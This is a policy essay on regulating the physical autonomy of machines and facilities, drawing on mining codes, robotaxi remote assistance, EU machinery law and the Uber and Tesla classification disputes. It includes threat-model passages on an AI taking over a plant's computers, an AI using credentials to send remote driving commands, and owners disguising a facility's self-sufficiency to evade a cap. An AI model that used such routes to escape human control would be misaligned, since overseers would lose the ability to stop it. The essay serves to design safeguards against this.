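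The department issued the code under the Mines Safety and Inspection Act 1994. New work health and safety laws replaced the health and safety parts of that legislation on March 31, 2022, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Minerals safety* page. Since then, official pages have linked the code to different acts. WorkSafe, the state's safety regulator, updated its page *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* in February 2025, and the page still links the code to the 1994 act. ABLIS, a government information service for businesses, lists the code under the Work Health and Safety Act 2020 on its page *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*.

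The second description is closer to the current position. WorkSafe's *Work health and safety and transitional codes of practice* explains that codes approved under the 1994 act remain in effect as if the minister had approved them under the 2020 act. This rule doesn't name the mining code but should cover it, because the minister approved the code under the 1994 act. The code therefore still has legal force, although some of the procedures it describes belong to the old law.

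An approved code has limited legal force because a company can use a different method if it is at least as safe. But a court can treat the code as evidence of what people know about a hazard and how to control it, and an inspector can refer to the code when ordering a company to fix a problem or stop work.

The binding rules are in Western Australia's *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022*. The state government lists the version dated May 15, 2026, as current. Under the old law, a company had to submit a project management plan before opening a driverless mine, and add to the plan if it brought driverless machines to an existing mine. According to an information sheet from the Department of Energy, Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, also titled *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022*, introducing or substantially changing driverless or remote-controlled mobile machines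 is now a "high risk mining activity", and the operator must give the regulator information about it. Operators that had obtained approval under the old law are treated as having already given this information.

A law on physical autonomy could use the same trigger, and a regulator would then know when a mine was about to replace some of its workers. But the trigger covers only mobile machines and production drills, so, like the FCC's definition, it would not cover a robot fixed to the workshop floor that rebuilt truck engines.

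### How the rules define an autonomous machine

The regulations class driverless trucks as "externally-controlled plant", which means machinery controlled in any way other than by an operator "located on or touching the plant". The category includes autonomous, semi-autonomous and remote-controlled machines, so a loader that a worker steers by radio from 50 meters away is in the same category as a truck that drives itself.

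Putting both machines in one category makes sense for safety, since neither has a driver in the cab who might notice a pedestrian. It would work badly for a cap on physical autonomy, because the loader would stop as soon as the worker left, while the truck might keep going. A company probably couldn't escape the category by putting a passenger in the cab, because the passenger wouldn't be controlling the truck. This is an advantage over a rule that only requires someone to be present.

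The regulations also define "earthmoving machinery" as "operator controlled plant" that digs, loads or moves earth and similar material, so the definition depends on the machine having an operator. It is unclear whether a self-driving truck still qualifies, or whether a controller in Perth counts as its operator. A legislature that wanted to restrict driverless machines would need to check whether its existing definitions also depend on an operator.

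The Department of Mines and Petroleum's 2015 code defines an autonomous machine as one intended to do its tasks "within a set of defined operations without human intervention or direct control". A semi-autonomous machine is intended to do only some of its tasks that way. As with TM Forum's network levels, the classification depends on which jobs count as part of the task. A truck that hauls rock by itself but needs a person to refuel it is autonomous if its task is hauling, and arguably semi-autonomous if its task includes refueling.

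Companies have little reason to argue about this, because the department calls both kinds "autonomous" and applies the same guidance to them, but a cap would give them a strong reason to do so.

The code's scope would also be too narrow for a law about whole facilities. It excludes remote operations centers, drones, purely remote-controlled machines, underground coal mines, laboratory robots on a fixed base, and machines that run on rails. The rail exclusion covers trains as well as the stackers and reclaimers that pile up ore and collect it again, although an appendix lists haulage trains among the possible uses of autonomy. A regulator who adopted this scope would assess the trucks but not the control room where staff supervise them or the trains that take the ore away.

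### Evidence, competence and control of the area

The department's main safety goal is for a driverless mine to be at least as safe as a mine with drivers could reasonably be expected to be, even if the communication system fails. When part of the system fails, a machine should shut down into a safe condition, but the code's glossary allows a "safe state" in which the machine is still operating, as long as a hazardous event is unlikely.

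A truck that parks when it loses contact with Perth and one that safely finishes its shift without contact could therefore both be acceptable. The second depends less on people, so a regulator measuring physical autonomy would need to know which kind a mine had. The regulator could ask the operator for the results of tests it ran before putting the trucks to work.

The code recommends collecting evidence that a system performs as designed. Companies should test the safety systems, the machines' performance and how the parts work together, following written procedures and recording each pass or failure. They should be able to trace each test to a particular version of the system. After the machines start work, the operator should review their performance periodically, keep a log of changes, and approve each change before anyone makes it. Independent auditors may take part.

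These records would be better evidence in one respect than California's old disengagement reports, because an inspector could tell which version of the software produced a result. But they mainly show whether a truck stays on its route and stops when told, not whether the fleet could work for a month without mechanics.

An operator must document its assessment of each worker's competence and should verify that competence before the worker starts. When equipment or procedures change, the operator must consult the affected workers, and retrain and reassess them as necessary. The department also lists staff turnover as a risk, because competent people take their knowledge of the site with them when they leave.

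A regulator could use the training records to count the people qualified for each essential job, and so work out how many would have to refuse to work before the mine stopped.

The code calls the place where driverless machines work the "autonomous area". Companies should control its entrances, mark its boundary, and consider building separate roads for light vehicles with drivers. They need a procedure for switching the area between driverless and ordinary operation, since someone who thinks the trucks are off could walk in front of one. For maintenance, they should mark off a safe work zone on the ground and in the software. Even an emergency crew should get a briefing from the mine's autonomy team before entering, and may need an escort.

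The department's guidance on reporting incidents has the same focus on injury:

| What the machine does | Reportable under the 1994 act? |
|---|---|
| Leaves its designated area because of a malfunction | Yes |
| Starts before the all-clear | Yes |
| Fails to stop, turn or change speed when commanded | Yes |
| Has a near miss with an oncoming vehicle | Possibly |
| Fails to start when commanded | No |

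The last row is reasonable in a safety code, because a parked truck is unlikely to hit anyone. A regulator measuring physical autonomy would want those cases most of all, since a truck that won't start may need a mechanic. California's reports on stranded cars come closer to recording such cases. The 2022 regulations set their own duty to report incidents, so the legal references in the 2015 guidance are out of date, but its examples still show what the department was looking for.

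### Rules that move people away from machines

Western Australian safety law requires companies to eliminate a risk where that is reasonably practicable, and otherwise to reduce it. The 2015 code applies this to driverless mining by advising companies to separate the machines from people wherever possible. Mine roads and other areas where mobile machines work also count as a "principal mining hazard", meaning a hazard with a reasonable potential to kill several people, and every operator must have a plan for managing such hazards. Having fewer people in these areas is an easy way to make them safer.

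A law that kept facilities dependent on people could therefore conflict with safety law. If it banned refueling robots so that the trucks would stop without human labor, people would have to keep going near the trucks to refuel them. Some might be hurt, and the company could fairly blame the ban. A better rule would reserve for people work they can do away from moving machines, such as rebuilding engines in a workshop outside the autonomous area. In the invented mine, however, this safer rule would be weaker, because it would limit survival time to two months instead of one day.

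A headcount would be as poor a guide to autonomy at a mine as at a data center. The regulations provide for noise officers, for example, who protect other workers' hearing and wouldn't be needed if everyone else left.

Mine operators already have to report the number of workers and their hours to the regulator every quarter. These figures would probably fall if a company replaced 160 truck drivers with 20 controllers in Perth, especially if the controllers didn't count as workers at the mine. But the figures wouldn't show that the controllers, or a few people with fuel tankers, could stop the trucks within a day.

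A mine could get better records by logging each entry at the controlled entrances to the autonomous area, along with the job done and the machine that would have stopped without it. The control room in Perth could also log the problems its staff cleared. Together, the two logs would cover most of the work in the table for the invented mine, but not repairs in a workshop outside the area.

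## How remote operation and software updates change a classification

A regulator who classifies a machine only once, before sale, can rate its autonomy too high or too low. The rating can be too high if someone operates the machine from a distant control room, like the ones in Perth, because the machine then looks more autonomous than it is. A software update can also make the machine more autonomous overnight, without any change to the hardware, which leaves the original rating too low.

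### Watching, advising and driving from a distance

Remote work on machines comes in three main types, and they differ most when the connection fails:

| Type | What the distant person does | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Watches, receives alerts, and may stop or restart the machine | The machine carries on unless its designers made it stop |
| Remote assistance | Answers questions or suggests a path, while the machine controls its own movement | The machine carries on until it needs help, or parks and waits |
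| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The machine has to stop |

One car can move between these types within a minute. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) tells US Senator Edward Markey that people can only advise Aurora's driverless trucks, never steer them. If nobody answers a truck's request, it makes a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's remote staff usually give advice too, but Tesla wrote to Markey that they can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

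An inspector should distinguish between losing the connection to remote staff and losing the staff themselves. Waymo says in its letter that its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection, so the whole fleet might park within minutes if someone cut every link. If the staff went home and left the links working, the cars might go on for much longer, because Waymo says that they resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. The company would have lost the same human labor in both cases. Waymo's engineers also programmed the cars to park after a lost connection, and they could change that with a software update.

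### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

In November 2023, The New York Times reported that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle, and that workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that remote staff were assisting the cars 2 to 4% of the time. These figures are compatible because the 1.5 workers included people who never advised a car. The figures are now historical, since General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

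Waymo is the main source of current figures on remote assistance. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half were in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Waymo's letter. Their work ranged from checking whether a car was clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A US team handled collisions, contact with police, and towing.

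That is about 43 cars per agent, but this ratio doesn't show how often the cars needed help. Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for each hour that an agent was on duty. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, the agents could have handled one for every three miles driven, which is within the range reported for Cruise. They could also have received so few requests that they spent most of the day waiting.

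Waymo and its competitors could show how much their cars depend on remote workers, but they treat the data as a trade secret. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote workers intervened, all seven refused to say, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The office concludes that the companies are hiding their cars' true level of autonomy. Waymo objects that the raw number of the cars' requests for help is a poor measure of performance because the cars resolve most of them on their own. That is a fair objection, but Waymo could publish the number of requests that an agent had to answer.

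The staffing ratio will also go out of date quickly. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target date. At 43 cars per agent, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 465 agents on duty. Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling, so it may need far fewer.

Even when the car is formally in control, a remote worker's advice can determine what it does. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave it wrong information. The companies had all said their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

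Waymo's letter describes its remote agents as a small part of the staff who support the fleet, alongside mechanics, electricians and service specialists. The agents work at four centers in two countries, and Waymo automatically moves work between them during an outage. If the agents at one center refused to work, the cars would therefore probably keep running.

### Humanoids with a person inside the headset

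A remote operator can make a humanoid look far more capable than it is, because the robot physically does the task while a person makes the decisions. In October 2025, the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid. For chores that the robot can't do alone, a customer can book a 1X employee to control it remotely. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO that month, a person in a virtual reality headset controlled it throughout.

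A regulator who watched that demonstration would have learned what NEO's body could do, but almost nothing about what the robot could do without people. That is useful for applying a capability-based law, because if a remote operator can load a dishwasher with the robot's hands, the hands are good enough and only the software is missing. To apply a dependency-based law, the regulator would need to know who was controlling the robot and for how many hours a week.

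1X also uses these remote sessions to train NEO, so the robot's dependence on remote operators may be as temporary as a chip plant's dependence on technicians whose work it records to train AI. A company whose robots need remote operators for every task may stop needing those operators sooner than another company stops needing a mechanic who services its robots once a month.

### Whether the distant worker has to be human

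An AI model might replace a car's remote assistant without anyone near the car noticing, just as it might replace a technician who advises plant staff by video.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads in approved operating areas, provided they have a "technical supervisor". The supervisor must be a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, but must be able to deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve maneuvers it proposes. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop.

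*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is less clear about whether a supervisor must be human. It covers factory and warehouse machines, but not ordinary road vehicles. It defines a supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery as "a person responsible for" supervising it, but elsewhere specifies "natural person" for a professional user and "natural or legal person" for a manufacturer. A company could therefore argue that it was the supervisor and that its software did the watching.

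The regulation also requires that such a machine be unable to operate when its "supervisory function" is inactive. This function is a device for receiving alerts and giving limited orders. It could be on with nobody attending it, so the requirement does not guarantee human involvement.

A statute that counts remote workers would have to specify that they be natural persons who make the decisions themselves. Otherwise a company could have an AI write every answer and pay someone to click "approve". A worker who approved 2,000 answers in an eight-hour shift would have about 14 seconds for each, including breaks. Inspectors could occasionally insert a wrong answer and see whether the worker rejected it. The statute should also require the machine to stop if no human answers. Otherwise it could operate at Sheridan and Verplank's level 6, where the machine proceeds unless the operator objects.

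But these rules would only show that people were making the decisions now. A regulator enforcing a cap should therefore calculate survival time twice, once assuming the remote staff are gone and once assuming software does their work. The second figure is the better guide to what the owner, or an AI that had taken over the owner's computers, could do at short notice.

### Software updates to approved cars

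UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, deals with a similar problem in road vehicles. If a carmaker changes a model's software after sale, the cars on the road may no longer match the version that received type approval. The European Union and Japan apply the regulation, but the United States doesn't.

The regulation requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing updates. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must work out whether it affects anything covered by the type approval. If it does, the carmaker has to go back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The software behind an approved function can carry an identification number, which changes when the software changes in a way that matters for approval. An inspector can read the number from the car and compare it with the records.

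This approach would be a good model for a law on physical autonomy, because it gives updates legal consequences without requiring a new test for every minor correction. One weakness is that the carmaker makes the first judgment about what an update affects. Another is that it protects only the properties that the authority originally approved. If nobody recorded how much human help a machine needed, nobody could show that an update had changed that amount.

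### When a modified machine counts as new

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and a 2006 directive applies until then. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper on a 2026 amendment confirms the date. The amendment requires the European Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI systems in machines, and these requirements must apply by August 2, 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

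The Machinery Regulation treats remote-controlled and autonomous machines differently. A person who guides a machine by remote control counts as its driver, and the machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. A mobile machine is autonomous if it has a mode in which it performs its essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator". Such a machine must work inside a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risks.

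Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the machine again. The change can be physical or digital, so a software update can qualify. But it has to meet all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety controls, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

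None of these conditions depends on how much human work the machine needs, so an update that replaced a hundred drivers would not be a substantial modification if it made the machine safer.

A new assessment doesn't always involve an outsider, because manufacturers check their own work for most machines. An independent body normally has to take part if machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A company might avoid this requirement by letting a learned model choose the route while a conventional scanner stops the robot before it hits anyone. The company might also argue that a model that doesn't change after installation isn't self-evolving.

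### RAND's proposal for updates by cable

Vermeer and colleagues propose bans on combinations of abilities, which would apply to a robot's hardware, but they also suggest controlling how the robot receives new software. Under one of their example policies, a robot could receive updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorized charging station. They give three reasons: robots would get urgent security fixes regularly, a faulty update couldn't cause an accident in the middle of a job, and attackers would find it harder to install their own software.

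The station would also be a convenient checkpoint for regulators. It could block any version not on an approved list and record which robots received which version and when. A company could no longer change a fleet's classification by radio without leaving a record at the station.

The delay would be short, though, because robots that charge every night could all receive a new model by morning. If the station accepted updates from the company's own server, whoever controlled that server would control the updates. The rule would be much stronger if the regulator, not the company, held the key that authorized new versions.

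Vermeer and colleagues also want robots to have a secure wireless connection through which authorized people can direct them away from hazards. This creates a gap if the connection can carry detailed driving commands, because an AI with the right credentials could send the same commands as a person without changing any software on the robot.

### A warehouse robot that no longer needs a driver

Suppose a warehouse in the Netherlands buys 60 wheeled robots in March 2027 to carry parts to the factory next door. The manufacturer has assessed them as remote-controlled machines. People in another city drive them over a video link, one person per robot. If the drivers stop work, every robot stops within about a second.

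A year later, the warehouse starts using an AI model that can drive the robots without help. The shelves hold enough parts for 40 days, and nothing else is likely to fail sooner if the power stays on. The warehouse's survival time has risen from about a second to 40 days, which would exceed a 30-day cap.

Most of the rules discussed so far would not require anyone to reclassify the robots. UN Regulation 156 and Germany's law apply to road vehicles. The FCC's definition covers robots that operate at a distance using commands, sensor data or both, so the robots would fall in the same category before and after the change. Western Australia would expect to be notified of a substantial change to remote-controlled machines, but only at a mine.

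That leaves the Machinery Regulation, where the answer depends on how the model arrived:

| How the AI model arrived | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer planned it before selling the robots | No |
| Nobody planned it, and the robots need new scanners wired into their safety controls | Yes, if it creates or increases a risk |
| Nobody planned it, but the existing scanners and fences are good enough | Probably not |
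| The model runs on a server and sends commands over the drivers' link | Unclear |

In the first case, the manufacturer should have assessed the driverless mode before sale, but no new assessment takes place when the drivers leave. In the second, whoever installs the model has to assess the robots again as autonomous machines. In the third, the robots' documentation stays the same after the drivers lose their jobs, although the robots would arguably now meet the definition of autonomous mobile machinery.

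The server is the hardest case because the robots themselves haven't changed. They still follow remote commands and stop if the signal fails. A regulator could argue that the robots and the server now form a single new machine, since the regulation covers machines "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". The company running the warehouse would then be the manufacturer of that machine and would have to assess it. The argument seems reasonable, but a company could dispute it for years while the robots ran without drivers.

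None of the four outcomes depends on the rise in survival time. A law on physical autonomy would need its own trigger, and it should cover any software change, on the machine or elsewhere, that removes a job people had to do or takes the facility past the limit. The owner would have to report the change before making it. Updates the manufacturer had already planned should count from the day of sale. This is the opposite of the European rule and closer to the FCC's rule on inverters.

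The law would also have to specify which earlier version each new version is compared with. Suppose each update cuts the number of times robots need help by 20%, and the owner has to report only cuts of 25% or more. If each version is compared with the one just before it, the robots could need help about 89% less often after ten updates without the owner having to report anything. If each version is instead compared with the last one the regulator approved, the owner would have to report the second update, when the total cut reached 36%.

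## How companies have avoided autonomy classifications

A reporting duty works only if owners admit how autonomous their machines are. Uber and Tesla both told California that their cars were not autonomous while advertising them to the public as self-driving. The state got Uber's cars off the road within a week in 2016. But it accepted Tesla's classification in 2020 and 2021, and did not rule that the company's advertising was misleading until December 2025.

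### Uber's monitored cars in San Francisco

California requires a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads. In 2016, state law defined autonomous technology by its "capability to drive a vehicle" without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. That September, a lawyer at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Uber whether a car in San Francisco was driving itself. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving program, replied that a person had been driving it to collect map data, according to emails quoted by TechYes. He added that Uber didn't intend to get a permit, because its self-driving cars needed a human monitor at all times.

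Uber began offering rides in its self-driving cars on December 14, 2016. Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016) reprints the letter in which the DMV told Uber that day to stop until it had a permit. Twenty other companies had permits. Levandowski argued in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco* that the cars couldn't drive without monitoring and so didn't meet the definition of an autonomous vehicle. He said they worked like Tesla's Autopilot, which needed no permit, and denied that Uber was exploiting a loophole.

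Witnesses soon reported Uber's cars running red lights. Thanawala (2016) reports in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* that Uber said one incident showed why the cars needed constant monitoring and therefore did not need a permit. On that reasoning, a self-driving system would avoid regulation if it drove badly enough to need constant monitoring.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, called Uber's reading of the law "textually plausible but contextually untenable". Smith explains in *Uber must follow California's laws* that the law's testing rules require a person to monitor the car. If monitoring took a car outside the law's definition, the rules would not apply to any test car. The legislature had defined a finished technology and then tried to regulate unfinished versions of it.

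Neri and Tigno (2016), of the state attorney general's office, threatened to seek a court order. On December 21, the DMV moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars, saying they had not been properly marked as test vehicles. This took the cars off the road without a court having to decide what "capability" meant. A regulator enforcing a cap on physical autonomy would benefit from a similar routine license that it could withdraw quickly.

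Getting a permit would not have delayed Uber much. The DMV said in a statement in Etopia News' *California DMV revokes Uber's driverless cars' registrations* (2016) that a permit could take less than 72 hours after a complete application. But permit holders had to file public reports of crashes and takeovers, so operating without a permit arguably gave Uber a competitive advantage, as Thanawala notes. Uber sent the cars to Arizona instead, although Fortune (2017) reports that by March Uber was discussing a permit with California. A cap on autonomy would give companies a much stronger reason to argue over classifications, because it would restrict what they could build as well as what they had to report.

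### Tesla's level 2 claim

In October 2020, Tesla gave selected drivers an unfinished "beta" version of software that could turn at intersections and respond to traffic lights. Tesla promoted it as "Full Self-Driving" but told California's DMV that it was at level 2, where the driver has to keep watching. In one letter, Tesla wrote that the software couldn't recognize or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles or construction zones, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To "Remain Largely Unchanged"* quotes another letter, in which Tesla wrote that even the final release would be at level 2. Tesla also reported no disengagements for 2020, saying it hadn't tested any autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads.

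Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, talked publicly about reaching level 5 by the end of 2021. The California DMV asked about this on a call that March. In a memo among the records it released (California DMV, 2021), Tesla's CJ Moore says that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality". Tesla told the DMV that moving to a higher level would require one or two million miles per driver interaction. The SAE scale contains no such requirement, and a company that can choose its own threshold can stay below it for a long time. Even one million miles is about 50 times the distance between disengagements in Waymo's 2025 tests, though an interaction and a disengagement are not quite the same.

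Besides relying on Tesla's letters, the DMV watched several demonstrations and consulted experts at the University of California, Berkeley, before agreeing that the software was at level 2, as TechYes reports. In one demonstration, it found that the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving on its own". The DMV told a state legislator that it would require permits if the software's capabilities later met the legal definition.

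Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, thought the software was already capable of driving without a monitor. He argued that a system can have this capability before it can drive safely, just as some children can drive, though not safely. He distinguishes a system's functional level, based on what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, based on what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Tesla's software was functionally driver assistance but aspirationally an automated driver, and he thinks California wrote its testing rules for that situation.

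Smith had treated Tesla more leniently in 2016, when it did not call its cars self-driving and its customers used them mainly for transportation. He changed his view after Tesla adopted the term and started using customers to test the software.

A law on facilities would need to settle the same question about capability. Without people, a plant might keep running but lose a third of its output and wear out its pumps twice as fast. If the law counted only plants that ran well, the owner could escape it by pointing to these losses. Survival time avoids this problem as long as the inspector measures when the plant stops, not when it becomes unprofitable.

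### Judging intent from evidence

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman go further than Smith. In JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021), they argue that Tesla was testing a level 4 feature, or at least a level 3 one. The SAE standard assigns levels by design intent, and they think regulators should infer that intent from evidence rather than accept the maker's label.

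Tesla said on its website that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Widen and Koopman find that this wording matches each part of SAE's definition of level 4. They also cite videos of drivers using the cars as if testing a level 4 system. They find no clear statement in Tesla's letters that the beta version itself was at level 2. Tesla had promised not to "deploy" an autonomous feature without a permit, but it might not count a test as deployment. Its promise about the "final release" would have little effect if the software stayed in beta indefinitely.

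NHTSA (2021), the federal road safety regulator, also disregarded the label "beta". It told Tesla that people were using the software on public roads, whatever the company called it.

Smith, Widen and Koopman agree that Tesla needed a permit but disagree about which one. Smith says that Tesla had designated its customers as test drivers, so the testing rules applied. Widen and Koopman read the regulations to mean that designated testers drive the manufacturer's cars, not their own. They conclude that Tesla was already deploying the cars to the public and needed a deployment permit, which has stricter conditions.

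Evidence of intent would catch some companies that label their machines dishonestly, but a company's intentions are a poor guide to what its machine can do. If California had relied on Musk's statements, it might have assigned level 5 to a car that couldn't respond to debris in the road. Widen and Koopman accept that a level 4 system can be incompetent, which makes sense in a law meant to control the testing of immature cars, but a cap on self-sufficiency has a different purpose. A factory that still needs 200 mechanics is not self-sufficient, even if its owner hopes to run it without workers. Evidence of the owner's intent is therefore a good reason to inspect the factory but not enough to classify it.

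### The marketing case

Widen and Koopman thought that Tesla needed a permit if it intended to build a level 4 system, and that its advertising was misleading if it didn't. California pursued Tesla over the advertising.

The DMV says it filed its accusations in November 2023. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that at a June 2024 hearing, Tesla's lawyers argued that the company had repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car, and that "capability" meant what the car could do after future updates. Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" since 2014 and 2016, according to Electrek (2026). Uber had similarly complained that the DMV knew about its cars for over a month before demanding a permit. A statute could prevent this argument by stating that a regulator's silence is not approval.

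The judge ruled against Tesla, finding that its choice of names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". She proposed suspending its licenses to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that the department had adopted her findings but permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension. The department also gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect.

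Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided a suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla has asked a court to overturn the false advertising ruling, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

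The state's case depended on the cars not being autonomous. CBT News reports that the judge found the name "Autopilot" misleading because the technology didn't reach level 3, 4 or 5. Her ruling supported what Tesla had told the DMV about its software, and the remedy changed the advertising, not the cars. A similar ruling would be of little use against a factory owner who told investors that a plant needed nobody and told the regulator that it needed 50 people, because the owner might have to correct the claim to investors but could leave the plant unchanged.

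### The dispute over "level 2+"

Carmakers and journalists use "level 2+" for systems that do nearly all the driving but leave the driver responsible. The SAE standard doesn't allow the term. Koopman called it "a totally made up marketing term" in 2022, but two years later he wanted legislators to define it. In his blog post *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (Safe Autonomy, 2024), he proposes classifying a level 2 feature as level 2+ if it can also turn at an intersection or use an on- or off-ramp. He would regulate level 2+ in the same category as level 3.

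His main reason is safety, since drivers stop paying attention when a car almost drives itself. He also says that regulations and proposals cover levels 3 to 5, so a company can avoid them by putting a prototype on the road and calling it level 2 or 2+.

SAE's position has some merit, because its levels are based on who does each part of the driving, and the driver's formal role is the same at level 2+ as at level 2. But this also makes the label easy to abuse. Koopman's line depends on something an inspector can see from the passenger seat, without knowing what the company intended. Companies might respond by selling cars that do everything except turn at intersections, though customers would probably notice the missing feature.

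Widen and Koopman (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, suggest relying less on the levels and distinguishing test platforms from production vehicles. For a factory, a visible dividing line like Koopman's might be more useful. An inspector could check whether the machines on site can replace a failed part in another machine, a capability that is hard to disguise with a label.

### Making a plant look dependent

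No law yet caps a facility's self-sufficiency, so the rest of this section is inferred from the driving cases. Suppose a 30-day cap applies to the solvent plant with a filter-cleaning robot and three months of raw material, and the owner wants the plant to look as if it needs people.

The simplest way to avoid classification is to describe the robot as a tool that assists technicians, much as Uber and Tesla described their software as assisting drivers. The law could respond by classifying the plant by what it does and giving inspectors access to purchase contracts, maintenance logs and strike plans. An owner who had told an insurer that the plant could run for two months during a strike would have trouble convincing the regulator that it could run for only five days. However, honest firms would also have to hand over sensitive documents, and a start-up that exaggerated its plant's autonomy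 to attract investors might face an unwarranted inspection.

The owner could also reserve a trivial task for a person. Uber's monitors were not trivial, since they had to stop the cars from running red lights, but its argument would have worked equally well if they had done nothing except watch. At the plant, the owner could install a switch that shuts down the reactor unless a technician turns a key every morning, and turn off the robot's filter program so that a technician has to clean the filter:

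| Human task | Plant stops without it after | Time needed to automate it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the key | 1 day | 1 hour, to bypass the switch |
| Cleaning the filter | 5 days | 1 day, to turn the robot's program back on |
| Unloading raw material | 3 months | 9 months, to build an automatic unloader |

If every task counts, the plant's survival time is one day, well under the cap. If the law excludes tasks that the owner could automate within 30 days, the survival time is three months, which exceeds the cap. Checking which jobs the robots on site can do would expose the filter trick but not the key, because bypassing a switch doesn't require a robot.

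This response would be expensive for honest firms. They would need an engineer's estimate for every essential job, and an owner could end up breaking the law because another company had started selling a better robot. The law would have to give such owners time to adjust. The response would also discourage switches like the one in the example, which could be a safeguard if the AI running the plant couldn't bypass them. Requiring those switches separately might be better than counting them as evidence that a plant needs people.

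### Narrow limits and divided ownership

A carmaker can limit a feature's official abilities by declaring a narrow operational design domain. But Koopman points out that the SAE standard doesn't require a car to refuse to run outside that domain, so a feature meant for highways may also work on city streets. The solvent plant's owner could similarly declare that the plant was designed to run alone only on weekends, even if nothing would prevent it from running alone on weekdays.

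Drafters could count only limits that the owner couldn't lift quickly. A tank that holds 20 days of raw material would count, but a 20-day maximum run set in the plant's software would not. But honest firms with smaller tanks would need more deliveries and lose production whenever one was late. If an epidemic kept staff and delivery drivers at home, a plant that made disinfectant might have to stop when people needed it most.

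None of the driving cases is a clear example of a company splitting a system among legal entities, but California had blocked an obvious way to do it. Under its permit rule, anyone who installs autonomous technology on a vehicle counts as a manufacturer, so Uber couldn't leave the permit to Volvo, which built the cars.

The solvent plant's owner could sell the robot to a contractor next door, which would send it over every five days. The plant would then own no robots, and its records would show that it relied on an outside firm for essential maintenance. The law could treat the two firms as one if they had the same owner or if the same software controlled both. The same test could apply to an owner who built several plants just below a size limit.

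An independent contractor is harder to deal with. If the law combined it with every plant it served, 200 unrelated customers could become one facility, and each would be responsible for staffing decisions it couldn't see. It would be fairer to combine only firms under common control and make independent contractors report which services they could provide without people. This reporting would still expose business secrets and add paperwork for small repair firms.

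### Moving to a looser jurisdiction

When Uber moved its self-driving cars from California to Arizona, Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them, saying "California may not want you, but we do," according to the Associated Press report *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona* (2016). A company can't move a chemical plant this way, but it can build its next one in another state or country.

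A government could respond by banning the sale of goods from any facility that broke the cap, wherever it was, much as the FCC controls which robots can enter the American market. Honest importers would have to get certificates from foreign suppliers, including some that wouldn't let inspectors in. Prices would probably rise, and the countries hosting the factories might retaliate.

A sales ban would also be weakest against the facilities that worry Cotra most, because a factory that used its whole output to build more factories would have nothing to sell. Restricting exports of chips and other parts it couldn't make would put more pressure on it, but only until it could make them itself or had stockpiled enough.

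### Discretion to reject avoidance schemes

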